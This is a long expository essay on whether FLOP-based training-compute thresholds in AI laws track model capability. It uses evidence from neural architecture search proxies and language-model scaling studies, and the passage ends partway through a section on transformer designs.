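# Whether FLOP Counts Can Stand In for AI Capability in Regulation

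## What is counted, and what a threshold asks of the count

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications. Each of these operations is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the number of FLOP used in training is a rough measure of how much computing went into the model.

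Several AI laws use compute thresholds, which are cutoffs in the number of FLOP used in training, to decide which models to regulate. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 for reporting. Developers can estimate the FLOP count before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and models trained with more compute have usually turned out to be more capable. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend these thresholds but call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

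The legal question is how crude the proxy can be before a threshold based on it picks out the wrong models. Some possibly relevant evidence comes from researchers who automate the design of neural networks. They have found that candidate networks which need more operations for a single use tend to be more accurate, and they use this count as a zero-cost proxy, a score for ranking untrained networks. Legal thresholds instead apply to the operations in a model's whole training, and they divide models into two groups rather than ranking them.

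### Totals, speeds and multiply-adds

FLOP measures an amount of computation, as kilometres measure distance, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips running for a week, or roughly a thousand running for a year. Because the total is the same in both cases, a developer with few machines cannot stay below the threshold by taking longer.

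The abbreviation invites mistakes because people use "FLOPs" to mean both floating point operations and floating point operations per second. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European rules, defines the measure as the "cumulative number of floating point operations per second", which makes no sense because one cannot accumulate a speed. The mistake could matter in practice because the US order set one threshold for the operations used to train a model and another for the capacity per second of a computing cluster.

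Forward-pass FLOPs should not be confused with training compute. Forward-pass FLOPs are the operations a network needs to process one input once, for instance to label one photograph. They follow from the network's design, so anyone who has the design can calculate them before training. Training compute is the total operations spent on training the model, and it also depends on how much data the developer puts through the network and how many times. Where training ends is open to dispute. A recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, often for a narrower purpose) and the production of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, because the published relationships between compute and performance concern that phase.

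FLOP counts also depend on a convention. A neural network mostly multiplies numbers by parameters and adds each product to a running sum. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that keeps records of AI training runs, counts each of these multiply-adds as two FLOP, and warns that some measuring software counts it as one because chips execute it as a single instruction. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an early attempt to estimate the training compute of well-known systems, had to convert between the conventions. For a large ResNet, a type of image network, OpenAI started from 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image, doubled them to get FLOP, tripled the result to allow for training, and multiplied by 1.2 million images to get about 8.2×10^16 FLOP for each pass through the data.

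Counting a multiply-add as one operation or two doesn't affect a ranking if every entry uses the same convention, but it can change whether a training run crosses a fixed threshold. A run of 6×10^24 multiply-adds may appear to fall below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but each multiply-add is two FLOP, so the total is 1.2×10^25.

### Where the factor of six comes from

For language models there is a shortcut:

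C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits the text into. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below 10^26.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) explains the factor of six. In the forward pass, each of the N parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works back from the error to find how each parameter should change, requires about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

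JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a technical guide, uses a single layer to show why the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. The computer has to find how the error depends on the layer's parameters, in order to update them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, in order to carry the calculation back to the previous layer. Each of these is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass.

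The shortcut omits some of the computation in attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the tokens before it. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues drop it because it was small for the models they studied, and it is still fairly small for much bigger ones. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The shortcut gave 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6%. They add that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of the parameters, N has to count only the active parameters.

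Researchers do not agree on what N includes, even in an ordinary model. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, while the 2022 study known as Chinchilla includes them. The difference is significant in small models. In the original 2017 transformer, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses as its worked example, embeddings make up 62 million of about 210 million parameters. Their share falls as models grow, because the table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows with the square of the width.

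A developer can also estimate total training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate within 30%. A reported total of 8×10^24 FLOP could therefore mean a true total between 5.6×10^24 and 1.04×10^25, a range that extends above the 10^25 threshold.

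### When the two counts give the same order

The six is a special case of a rule that fits most neural networks:

training compute ≈ 3 × forward-pass FLOPs × examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The factor of three comes from one forward pass plus a backward pass that takes twice as many operations. In a language model, the forward pass takes 2N operations per token, so the rule gives 6ND again, as Epoch AI notes.

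The rule shows when forward-pass FLOPs and training compute are interchangeable. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field that automates network design. It defines the task as searching a given set of designs, called the search space, for the one with the highest accuracy when trained on a given dataset with a given training pipeline. If every candidate gets the same examples for the same number of epochs, training compute is forward-pass FLOPs times a constant, so both counts rank the candidates in the same order.

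A small image network that needs 10^8 FLOP per image for a forward pass, and trains on 50,000 images for 200 epochs, processes ten million images in all. Its training compute is 3 × 10^8 × 10^7 = 3×10^15 FLOP. A second network with twice the forward-pass count, trained the same way, takes 6×10^15. Both are far below the scale of the laws, since 10^25 FLOP is more than three billion times the first figure. Even if the correlation among such networks were perfect, applying it to the models regulators worry about would mean extrapolating over more than nine orders of magnitude.

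The multiplier of three is approximate. According to Epoch AI, the backward pass takes one to three times as much computation as the forward pass, depending on the batch size (the number of examples processed between updates) and on which layers account for most of the computation. The multiplier can therefore range from two to four. Candidates in one search space tend to have similar layers and the same batch size, so this variation should mostly affect comparisons between candidates with nearly equal counts.

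Differences in training recipe make forward-pass FLOPs a much worse guide to training compute. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission works through several unnamed small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The larger model needs about six times as many operations per token, but its training compute is lower, at 7.5×10^22 FLOP against 1.3×10^23. Developers of language models choose their own data and length of training, so a finding about forward-pass FLOPs among networks with a common recipe cannot be assumed to apply to language models.

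### Putting models in order and drawing a line

A ranking alone is useful in an architecture search, which can train the candidates near the top and ignore the rest. A ranking is usually scored by its rank correlation with another ranking, which runs from −1, when one is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they agree completely. Spearman's version compares each item's positions in the two rankings. Kendall's is the share of pairs of items that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

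A legal line needs more than an order. To see what, suppose that a regulator could score capability on a single scale, and that within an architecture family (models that share a basic design and differ mainly in size) the score is

a + b·log10(C)

The logarithm means that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, b. The constant a measures how well the family does for a given amount of compute.

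This form has empirical support. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reduces benchmark scores for 77 openly available language models from 21 families to a few underlying measures of capability. Where training compute could be established, the main measure rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family that used a controlled training recipe, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The paper's model gives each family its own slope and constant, because families turn compute into capability at different rates.

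Now invent two families with the same slope. Family A scores 10·log10(C) − 190 and family B scores 10·log10(C) − 180. B's developers get ten points more from the same compute or, put the other way round, need a tenth of the compute for the same score. Let the regulator be concerned about any model that scores 60 or more, and let the line stand at 10^25. Here are three models from each family, in order of training compute:

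| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Of concern? | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 4×10^23 | 56.0 | no | no |
| A1 | 1×10^24 | 50.0 | no | no |
| B2 | 3×10^24 | 64.8 | yes | no |
| A2 | 6×10^24 | 57.8 | no | no |
| A3 | 2×10^25 | 63.0 | yes | yes |
| B3 | 5×10^25 | 77.0 | yes | yes |

Within each family, models that used more compute score higher. But across families, the threshold covers A3, which scores 63.0, and misses B2, which scores 64.8. B2 is a missed model, meaning one that is capable enough to concern the regulator but falls below the threshold. No compute threshold sorts all six models correctly, because any threshold that covers B2 also covers A2, which used twice as much compute but scored only 57.8. Lowering the threshold to 2×10^24, for example, would cover B2 but make A2 a needlessly covered model, meaning one that falls above the threshold but is of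 no special concern.

The rank correlation does little to reveal this. For the six models together, Spearman's is 0.77 and Kendall's is 0.6, which seem fairly high. Some of the shortfall from 1 is harmless. Compute ranks A1 above B1 and the scores rank it below, but neither model is of concern and neither is above the threshold. The problem comes from B2. Rank correlation within a family is also unaffected by the constant a. Adding ten points to every score in family A leaves its internal order unchanged but lowers the compute at which the family reaches 60 from 10^25 to 10^24.

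In general, a family reaches a score S when log10(C) = (S − a)/b. A compute threshold requires this value to be about the same for every family whose models the regulator might assess. Correlations within families, however high, cannot establish that.

Range restriction is a further reason to distrust a correlation taken over all models. A correlation usually weakens when it is calculated over a narrow range of cases. Across a wide range of compute, differences in scale outweigh other influences on capability, but those influences matter more among models with similar compute. In the table, the Spearman correlation falls from 0.77 for all models to 0.5 for the three highest-scoring ones. For the three models with compute between 3×10^24 and 2×10^25 FLOP, which are near the threshold, it is −0.5, so more compute tends to go with a lower score. These models are invented, so the figures prove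 nothing about real ones. But a regulator's difficult cases are the models near the threshold, and a correlation across all models is a poor guide to those.

*Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits an equation of much the same form to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The equation relates a transformed score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the logarithm of training compute, with separate constants for the period of release and for the developer. Compared with a baseline of small developers, DeepSeek's models turned compute into test performance 2.3 times as efficiently, and Microsoft's 60.5 times. The gap between those two developers is therefore about 26-fold, larger than the tenfold gap in the invented example. Compute varied much more, with models at the 95th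 percentile using 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. Compute should therefore be good at distinguishing the most capable models from the least capable, and worse at distinguishing those in between.

Mertens and colleagues also report something close to a real case of range restriction. They split 122 models from major developers at the median training compute, which limits how much compute varies within each half. After the split, shared technical progress over time accounted for more of the differences in performance than it had across all 122 models.

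In the invented example, the problems of counting have smaller effects than the difference between the families, which is ten points. The Commission's 30% tolerance corresponds to about one point, and counting multiply-adds once instead of twice corresponds to three. A regulator could settle every dispute about what to include in N and still have B2 below the line.

The example's most generous assumption is that capability lies on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes this, and predicts each model's benchmark scores from one capability number. The predictions are good where data are plentiful, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but they fail on some benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues found that one measure accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among their models and that three accounted for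 about 97%. A model with a middling general score might still excel at the one capability a regulator fears, and a threshold based on even a perfect forecast of that score would then misclassify it.

Needlessly covering a model and missing one have different consequences. A needlessly covered model burdens its developer with evaluations and paperwork, and Erben and colleagues add that a threshold set too low could hamper research institutions and smaller developers and overload the regulator's staff. A missed model may do no harm, or it may cause the very harm that the law exists to prevent. How to weigh these errors depends on what happens to models above the threshold. If the threshold is a first filter, an inexpensive test that selects models for closer examination without judging them dangerous, then that examination can release A2 with moderate effort, but B2 is never examined unless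 the regulator has some other way to call it in. This favors a low threshold, as long as there are enough people to examine the models it selects. The argument is weaker when crossing the threshold by itself brings heavy duties, because A2's developer then bears them for a model that was never of concern.

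## Ranking untrained image networks by FLOPs

Like regulators, researchers who automate the design of neural networks want to know how good a network will be before anyone trains it. They have tried many scores that take little compute, including forward-pass FLOPs. Their networks are small enough that they can also train thousands of them and check how well each score predicted performance.

A standard test case is NAS-Bench-201, a search space of image classifiers. Each network repeats a small block called a cell. The cell has six connections, and each connection takes one of five options: a convolution in either of two sizes, a pooling step, a skip connection, or nothing. A convolution slides a small grid of parameters across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Pooling averages neighbouring values, and a skip connection copies its input unchanged. Six connections with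 five options each give 5^6 = 15,625 networks.

The benchmark's creators trained all of these networks and published the accuracies, so anyone can look up the true ranking. Few search spaces allow this. The DARTS space, which researchers use for more realistic searches, contains about 10^18 networks. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fully training one of them takes about 1.5 days on a single GPU. Training them all on that GPU would take about 4×10^15 years.

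Early searches trained as many candidate networks as the available compute allowed, which took thousands of GPU-days according to *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026). *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) surveys later methods that need less compute. Some train only one large network that contains all the candidates, which takes tens of GPU-hours or less. A zero-cost proxy requires no training during the search.

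### What FLOPs compete with

To compute a typical proxy, a program gives the candidate network random parameters, runs one small batch of images through it, often runs the backward pass as well, and reduces the result to a single number. It never updates the parameters. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) ran 13 proxies on ordinary processors, and each score took 2.6 seconds on average. Forward-pass FLOPs are even simpler to compute, because they can be calculated from the network's design.

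One of the strongest competing scores is nwot, short for "NAS without training". Most units in these networks output zero unless their input is positive, so each unit is either on or off for a given image, and the units' states form a string of ones and zeros. For a network with N units, nwot builds a table K whose entry for each pair of images in the batch is N − d, where d is the number of places in which their strings differ. The score is the logarithm of the determinant of K.

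With only two images, the determinant is N² − (N − d)², or d(2N − d). For a network with ten units, it is 0 if the strings are identical, 19 if they differ in one place and 75 if they differ in five. A high score therefore means the untrained network already responds differently to different images, which should make it easier to train to tell them apart. But the score also grows with the number of units. If half the units differ, the determinant is 75 for a network with ten units and 7,500 for one with 100.

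Another common proxy, synflow, needs no images. The program feeds in an input of all ones, treats every parameter as positive, and adds up the output, R. In the notation of Mao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FENAS*, the score is the sum over all parameters w of

|w| × |∂R/∂w|

Each term measures how much of the output passes through one parameter. If a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and both parameters are 0.5, the output is 0.25. Each parameter contributes 0.25, so the score is 0.5. Adding a second hidden unit with the same parameters doubles the score to 1.

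Synflow also depends heavily on size. Krishnakumar and colleagues summarise a 2021 proof by Ning and colleagues that adding a fully connected layer to a simple network raises its synflow score, and Yang and colleagues cite the same work as showing that synflow is essentially a smoothed parameter count. The comparison is therefore partly between different measures of network size, which helps to explain why the simplest measures have done so well.

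### Thirteen proxies on 28 tasks

Researchers first used FLOP and parameter counts as baselines that more complex proxies should beat, but many did not. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (2021) reported that FLOPs and parameters tied for the second-highest Kendall correlation among the zero-cost scores it compared on NAS-Bench-201 using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

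Krishnakumar and colleagues made the broadest early comparison, computing 13 proxies, including FLOPs and parameter count, for 44,798 networks. Their 28 benchmarks each paired one of several search spaces with a task. Most of the tasks are image classification, but others involve reconstructing an image, labeling every pixel, or working out the layout of a room. For each proxy and benchmark, they drew 1,000 networks at random where that many were available, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the proxy's ranking and the ranking by accuracy after training.

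FLOPs and nwot had the highest correlations across the benchmarks, though no proxy did well everywhere. Nearly all of them did well on NAS-Bench-201, but all did poorly on average on room layout and image reconstruction in one of the other search spaces. A researcher who tested only on NAS-Bench-201, the popular benchmark, would have overrated some proxies, such as snip, which scores parameters by their effect on the error and fell behind FLOPs and parameter counts elsewhere.

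FLOPs' own correlation varies a good deal between spaces. All the figures below except the last row come from Yang and colleagues, who took the three for TransNAS-Bench-101 from the scores published with NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero. Krishnakumar and colleagues report the last row, for a space that engineers have used to design efficient networks for real applications.

| Search space | Task | Spearman correlation of forward-pass FLOPs with accuracy |
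|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.753 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.727 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | ImageNet16-120 (120 classes, tiny images) | 0.691 |
| NAS-Bench-101 | CIFAR-10 | 0.397 |
| TransNAS-Bench-101 | recognising scenes | 0.653 |
| TransNAS-Bench-101 | recognising objects | 0.462 |
| TransNAS-Bench-101 | solving jigsaws of image pieces | 0.450 |
| FBNet | image classification (100 networks) | 0.648 |

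The two CIFAR-10 rows are the most informative, because they use the same images and differ only in the set of candidate designs. NAS-Bench-101 lets the cell's wiring vary more freely, and the correlation for FLOPs is little more than half as high there. On FBNet, FLOPs had the highest correlation of the eight proxies tested, at 0.648. The next best, snip, reached 0.510, and two of the others had negative correlations.

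### Convolutions, skip connections and size

Krishnakumar and colleagues also looked for the kinds of network that each proxy ranks too high. They correlated both the proxy's scores and the networks' accuracy with simple design features, such as the number of parameters. A proxy is biased towards a feature if its scores correlate with that feature much more strongly than accuracy does.

In NAS-Bench-101, the number of parameters has a correlation of 1.00 with FLOPs but only 0.09 with accuracy. In NAS-Bench-301, which covers the DARTS space, the figures are 0.99 and 0.47. FLOPs therefore track size almost exactly in both spaces, but size predicts accuracy much better in the DARTS space. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line, so a few extreme cases, such as networks that fail to train, can lower them. This may be why 0.09 is so far below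 the rank correlation of 0.397 on NAS-Bench-101.

Ranking by FLOPs favours convolutions because they add many operations to the count. A 3×3 convolution that takes in 16 channels (layers of image data) and puts out 16, at 32×32 positions, performs 9 × 16 × 16 × 1,024 multiply-adds, or about 4.7 million FLOP at two FLOP per multiply-add. A skip connection in the same place performs none, so the ranking always puts the network with the convolution above an otherwise identical network with the skip connection, whatever the effect on accuracy.

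More convolutions tend to help accuracy, though less than a FLOP count implies. How far convolutions outnumber pooling steps correlates with FLOPs at 0.59 on NAS-Bench-201 and 0.70 on NAS-Bench-301, but with accuracy at only 0.36 and 0.45. In NAS-Bench-301, networks with more skip connections tend to have fewer FLOPs (−0.35) but slightly higher accuracy (0.13), so ranking by FLOPs wrongly penalizes skip connections. Skip connections can make a deep network easier to train, without adding operations, by giving the error signal a short route back to the early layers.

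Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to correct for bias by dividing each score by the biased feature plus a constant, which they tuned. For synflow, which overrates networks with many active connections, this raised the correlation with accuracy on one NAS-Bench-201 task from 0.68 to 0.71. It did not help for FLOPs on NAS-Bench-301. When they tuned the constant until FLOPs and accuracy had about the same relation to skip connections, FLOPs' correlation with accuracy fell from 0.43 to −0.05. When they tuned it for the best correlation instead, the result was again 0.43. Most of what made FLOPs informative in that space seems to have come from the same source as the bias.

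### Among the best networks

The correlations above cover good and bad networks alike. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on the most accurate 5% of networks, the ones a search is meant to find. On NAS-Bench-201, the correlation fell sharply for every proxy except one. On NATS-Bench, a related space in which only layer widths vary, it fell for most proxies, including FLOPs and parameter count. When the survey narrowed the pool in steps from all networks towards the most accurate, the correlations for both counts dropped substantially.

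The survey also shows how far networks chosen by FLOPs fall short of the best available. On CIFAR-100 in NAS-Bench-201, the chosen network reached 71.11% accuracy, compared with 73.51% for the best. On ImageNet16-120, the figures were 41.44% and 47.31%. The gaps on NATS-Bench were smaller, at 0.64 and 2 percentage points. FLOPs still did much better than Synflow, which gave 62.22% and 26.08% on the same NAS-Bench-201 tasks.

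Some of the fall in correlation is simply range restriction. Suppose that FLOPs and accuracy followed a joint bell curve with a correlation r of 0.73, about the figure for CIFAR-100 on NAS-Bench-201. Among the top 5% by accuracy, the spread of accuracies would be only about 0.37 times the spread among all networks. Calling that ratio k, the usual formula for range restriction gives a correlation among the top networks of

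rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²) ≈ 0.37

The correlation halves even though FLOPs are exactly as informative about a top network as about any other.

This matters for a rule aimed at the most capable models, but how well a threshold separates those models from the rest is a better test of the rule than the correlation at the top. In the same bell-curve example, a threshold that covers the 5% of networks with the most FLOPs would catch only about two in five of the 5% with the highest accuracy. To catch nine in ten, it would have to cover more than a quarter of all networks. Even with a correlation of 0.73, then, a threshold can miss many of the most capable models, and a regulator who wants to miss few of them has to cover many others needlessly.

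Real proxies can pick out far fewer of the best networks than the bell curve suggests. Touayouch and colleagues ranked all of NAS-Bench-201 by each of several scores and counted how many of the 100 most accurate networks appeared among the first 200. On CIFAR-10, nwot had the highest Spearman correlation of the 13 proxies, at 0.775. Under a joint bell curve with that correlation, its first 200 networks would include more than forty of the best 100. They included none, whereas 200 networks drawn at random would include one or two. Synflow had a lower overall correlation, but its first 200 included 22. On CIFAR-100, the counts were 7 for nwot and 36 for synflow.

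Touayouch and colleagues do not give this count for FLOPs, so the result for nwot cannot be applied to FLOPs directly. It does show that a high correlation over a whole population does not guarantee an accurate ranking of the best networks. Most of the pairs in such a correlation compare a mediocre network with a bad or good one, and a proxy can get nearly all of those right while still misranking the very best. The same could be true of training compute among AI models, and a regulator could find out only by checking the most capable models separately.

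### When size varies and when structure varies

By 2026 researchers had proposed many more proxies, and several are clearly better than FLOPs on NAS-Bench-201. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) reports a new proxy that outperforms FLOPs, which score 0.730 in its comparison. But nearly every proxy does well on that benchmark, and the harder test is whether a proxy keeps its lead in other search spaces. *InTrain* (2026) lists inconsistency across datasets and search spaces as a known problem with many proxies.

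Yang and colleagues ran most of the leading proxies under one procedure on four spaces. In three of them, the networks differ mainly in which operations they contain and how these connect. In the fourth, the size space of NATS-Bench, the operations and connections are fixed and only the width of each layer changes. Their averages for some of the scores are as follows.

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench, size only |
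|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-pass FLOPs | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.522 | 0.512 |
| Parameters | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.510 | 0.824 |
| nwot | 0.759 | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.488 |
| Synflow | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.555 | 0.891 |
| ZiCo | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.841 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.608 | 0.756 |

They conclude that no single proxy robustly beats the plain counts in both kinds of space. AZ-NAS, which combines several measures, fits that conclusion. It is well ahead where structure varies but behind the parameter count where size varies. ZiCo, which scores how stable the gradients are, fits less well, because their own table puts it ahead of both counts in all four spaces. Its lead over the parameter count in the size space is 0.017, about twice the 0.008 spread they report between runs, so their conclusion depends heavily on what "robustly" means.

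The 0.512 for FLOPs in the size space is more surprising, because one would expect a count of operations to do best when networks differ only in size. The figure doesn't support Yang and colleagues' grouping of FLOPs with parameters and synflow as measures that are strong when size varies. On CIFAR-100 it drops to 0.301, while parameters reach 0.723.

A likely reason is that FLOP and parameter counts weight layers differently. These networks shrink the image as it passes through, so a convolution's parameters are applied at 32×32 = 1,024 positions per image in the early layers and at 8×8 = 64 in the late layers. Widening an early layer therefore adds many FLOPs and few parameters, and widening a late one does the opposite. In NAS-Bench-201 the same cell appears at every stage, so changing it moves both counts together, and Touayouch and colleagues find that they correlate at 0.996. In the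 size space each layer's width changes separately, so the two counts are less closely tied. If extra width is more useful in the late layers, ranking by FLOPs will place some worse networks above better ones.

In other search spaces, FLOPs predict accuracy better than parameter counts do. *Prioritized Architecture Sampling with Monto-Carlo Tree Search* (2021) examined NAS-Bench-Macro, where each layer can hold a larger block, a smaller block or none. FLOPs had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with accuracy, compared with 0.32 for parameter counts. The most accurate network used mostly large blocks but left the last layer empty. Which measure of size works better therefore depends on the designs being compared, and results from one space would have misled a researcher working in the other.

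Li and colleagues came closest to testing a mixed population, with 200 convolutional networks and 100 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The networks came from a public library of established designs and were not generated from a template. In each group, FLOPs and parameter counts correlated more strongly with accuracy than the more elaborate proxies did. Among ResNets alone, a single architecture family in several sizes and widths, both counts had correlations above 0.9. These are much higher than the 0.397 on NAS-Bench-101, and the difference comes from the choice of networks.

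### From image networks to legal thresholds

The correlation between FLOPs and accuracy depends on which networks are compared. It is above 0.9 for ResNets but 0.30 for one task in the size space. This part of the evidence does transfer to law, because it needs no assumption about scale. Whether a strong relationship between training compute and capability among existing models holds for future models depends on whether developers keep building similar ones. The relationship may hold less well for law than for architecture search, because developers can change their designs in response to a threshold, while the networks in a search space stay the same whatever score the researcher uses.

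The particular numbers do not transfer, because they come from small classifiers many orders of magnitude below any legal threshold. They also measure forward-pass FLOPs, which rank networks in the same order as training compute only because every candidate in these benchmarks has the same training recipe. Li and colleagues preserved that condition even in their mixed test by leaving out any network that was pre-trained on other data or trained on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation).

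Yang and colleagues provide some evidence of what happens when the training recipe changes. They report how parameter count, though not FLOPs, correlates with accuracy for 200 small vision transformers on several datasets, with and without distillation. On a dataset of flower photographs, the correlation was 0.451 without distillation and 0.855 with it. On a medical dataset called Chaoyang, it was 0.060 without and 0.429 with. Distillation made size a better predictor of accuracy in these cases, so changing the recipe need not weaken the relationship. But the differences are large enough that a correlation measured under one recipe is a poor guide to the correlation under another.

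The ranking of networks also depends on the task. *FEAR* (2021) describes an experiment on Synthetic CIFAR10, an artificial dataset made by passing each image through ten networks with random parameters and labeling it with the number of the network that gave the highest output. Designs that had done very well on CIFAR-10 did less well on this dataset, and the zero-cost scores tested had almost no correlation with the new ranking. A network's forward-pass FLOPs do not depend on the labels, so if new labels change the true ranking, a ranking by FLOPs must be wrong for at least one set of labels. Training compute has the same limitation when a law covers several dangerous capabilities.

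An error rate that is acceptable in a search for network designs could be far too high in a law, because the mistakes have different consequences. Li and colleagues compared a search guided by FLOPs with a method that trains one large network, then trained the design that each had selected. The FLOP search took 1.5 GPU-hours and found a network with 73.08% accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection. The other method took 200 GPU-hours and found one with 74.39%. Many engineers would accept losing 1.3 percentage points to save more than 99% of the GPU-hours. The search may have passed over hundreds of better networks, but failing to build them harms nobody. If a legal threshold misses a model, however, its developer can release it without the examination that the law intended.

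Searchers can also correct their proxies with a little training. Yang and colleagues trained about 6% of the networks in each space for about 15% of the usual time, which is roughly 1% of the time needed to train every network fully. They used the early results to adjust a ranking built from five proxies. This raised the correlation in the size space from 0.747 to 0.894, and the lowest correlation across the four spaces was 0.715. Mao and colleagues needed the final accuracies of only 78 networks to combine four proxies, including parameter count, into a predictor with a Kendall correlation of 0.695 on NAS-Bench-201. FLOPs alone had a Kendall correlation of 0.578 there in Yang and colleagues' tests.

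Regulators can use this idea more easily than the proxies themselves, because developers test large models during training. A law could let regulators use compute to choose which developers to ask for interim test results, then use those results to choose which models near the threshold to evaluate fully. This would miss capable models trained with too little compute to prompt a request.

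## Language models of different design and origin at equal compute

Most models near the legal thresholds are language models, which differ from small image classifiers in size and in almost everything about their training. Researchers have measured how well size or compute predicts the quality of language models within one design, across designs that share a training recipe, and across developers who chose their own designs, data and methods. Size or compute predicts quality almost perfectly within one design but much less well across developers, whose models a law has to compare.

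### One design in many shapes

In *LiteTransformerSearch*, Javaheripi, de Rosa and colleagues (2022) looked for small language models that would run quickly on phones and laptops. All the candidates were decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT. These models are stacks of layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward network that processes every token separately. The candidates had 2 to 16 layers and differed in width, number of attention heads and feed-forward network size. Each layer could have its own settings, so there were more than 10^54 possible designs.

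The researchers sampled 200 designs at random, trained them fully and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. They ranked the designs by perplexity and by the number of parameters in their layers, leaving out the embedding table and the output step. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on a dataset of Wikipedia articles and 0.99 on a larger dataset, One Billion Word. The total number of parameters correlated less closely with perplexity, because one setting of the embedding table changed the total considerably but barely affected perplexity.

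This ranking is by parameters, but ranking the models by forward-pass FLOPs or training compute should give almost the same order, because candidates trained on the same dataset used the same training recipe.

The correlation of 0.97 is far above the 0.397 for FLOPs on NAS-Bench-101, and the search space explains much of the difference. Here every candidate has the same kinds of layer in the same order, and only the sizes vary. The researchers also required each feed-forward network to be at least twice as wide as its layer, which excluded designs whose training tends to collapse. Within these limits, shape had little effect on perplexity, which stayed within 12.8% of the median when the researchers fixed the parameter count and varied the ratio of width to depth from 1 to 630.

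They also checked whether the shared training recipe had inflated the correlation. For 100 models, they chose the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) separately for each design, and the correlation fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. But this changed the recipe only slightly, and the models were small. The largest had up to 500 million parameters and were trained on 28 billion tokens, using at most 8.4×10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold.

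Scaling laws cover a much wider range of compute. For a fixed architecture and dataset, researchers train models of several sizes and fit a curve, which Ruan and colleagues write as

L = c/C^γ + h

Here L is the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), C is training compute, and c, γ and h are constants. More compute doesn't reduce h. If γ is 0.05, ten times as much compute shrinks the rest of the loss by about 11%. The constants describe one architecture trained on one kind of data, and the law gives no way to work out their values for a different architecture or different data.

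*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of data and with the same loss had similar scores on a wide variety of tasks, even if they differed in size, length of training or architecture. If that holds generally, a better architecture can reach the same loss, and so the same capability, with less compute. However, competing developers rarely train on the same mix of data, so comparisons between their models rarely meet this condition.

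### Ten designs with one training recipe

For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of about ten designs, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained each model for 2^19 steps on the same collection of web text, then fine-tuned it on the same mixture of language tasks. They report forward-pass FLOPs, which are also a fair guide to relative training compute because the models share a training recipe.

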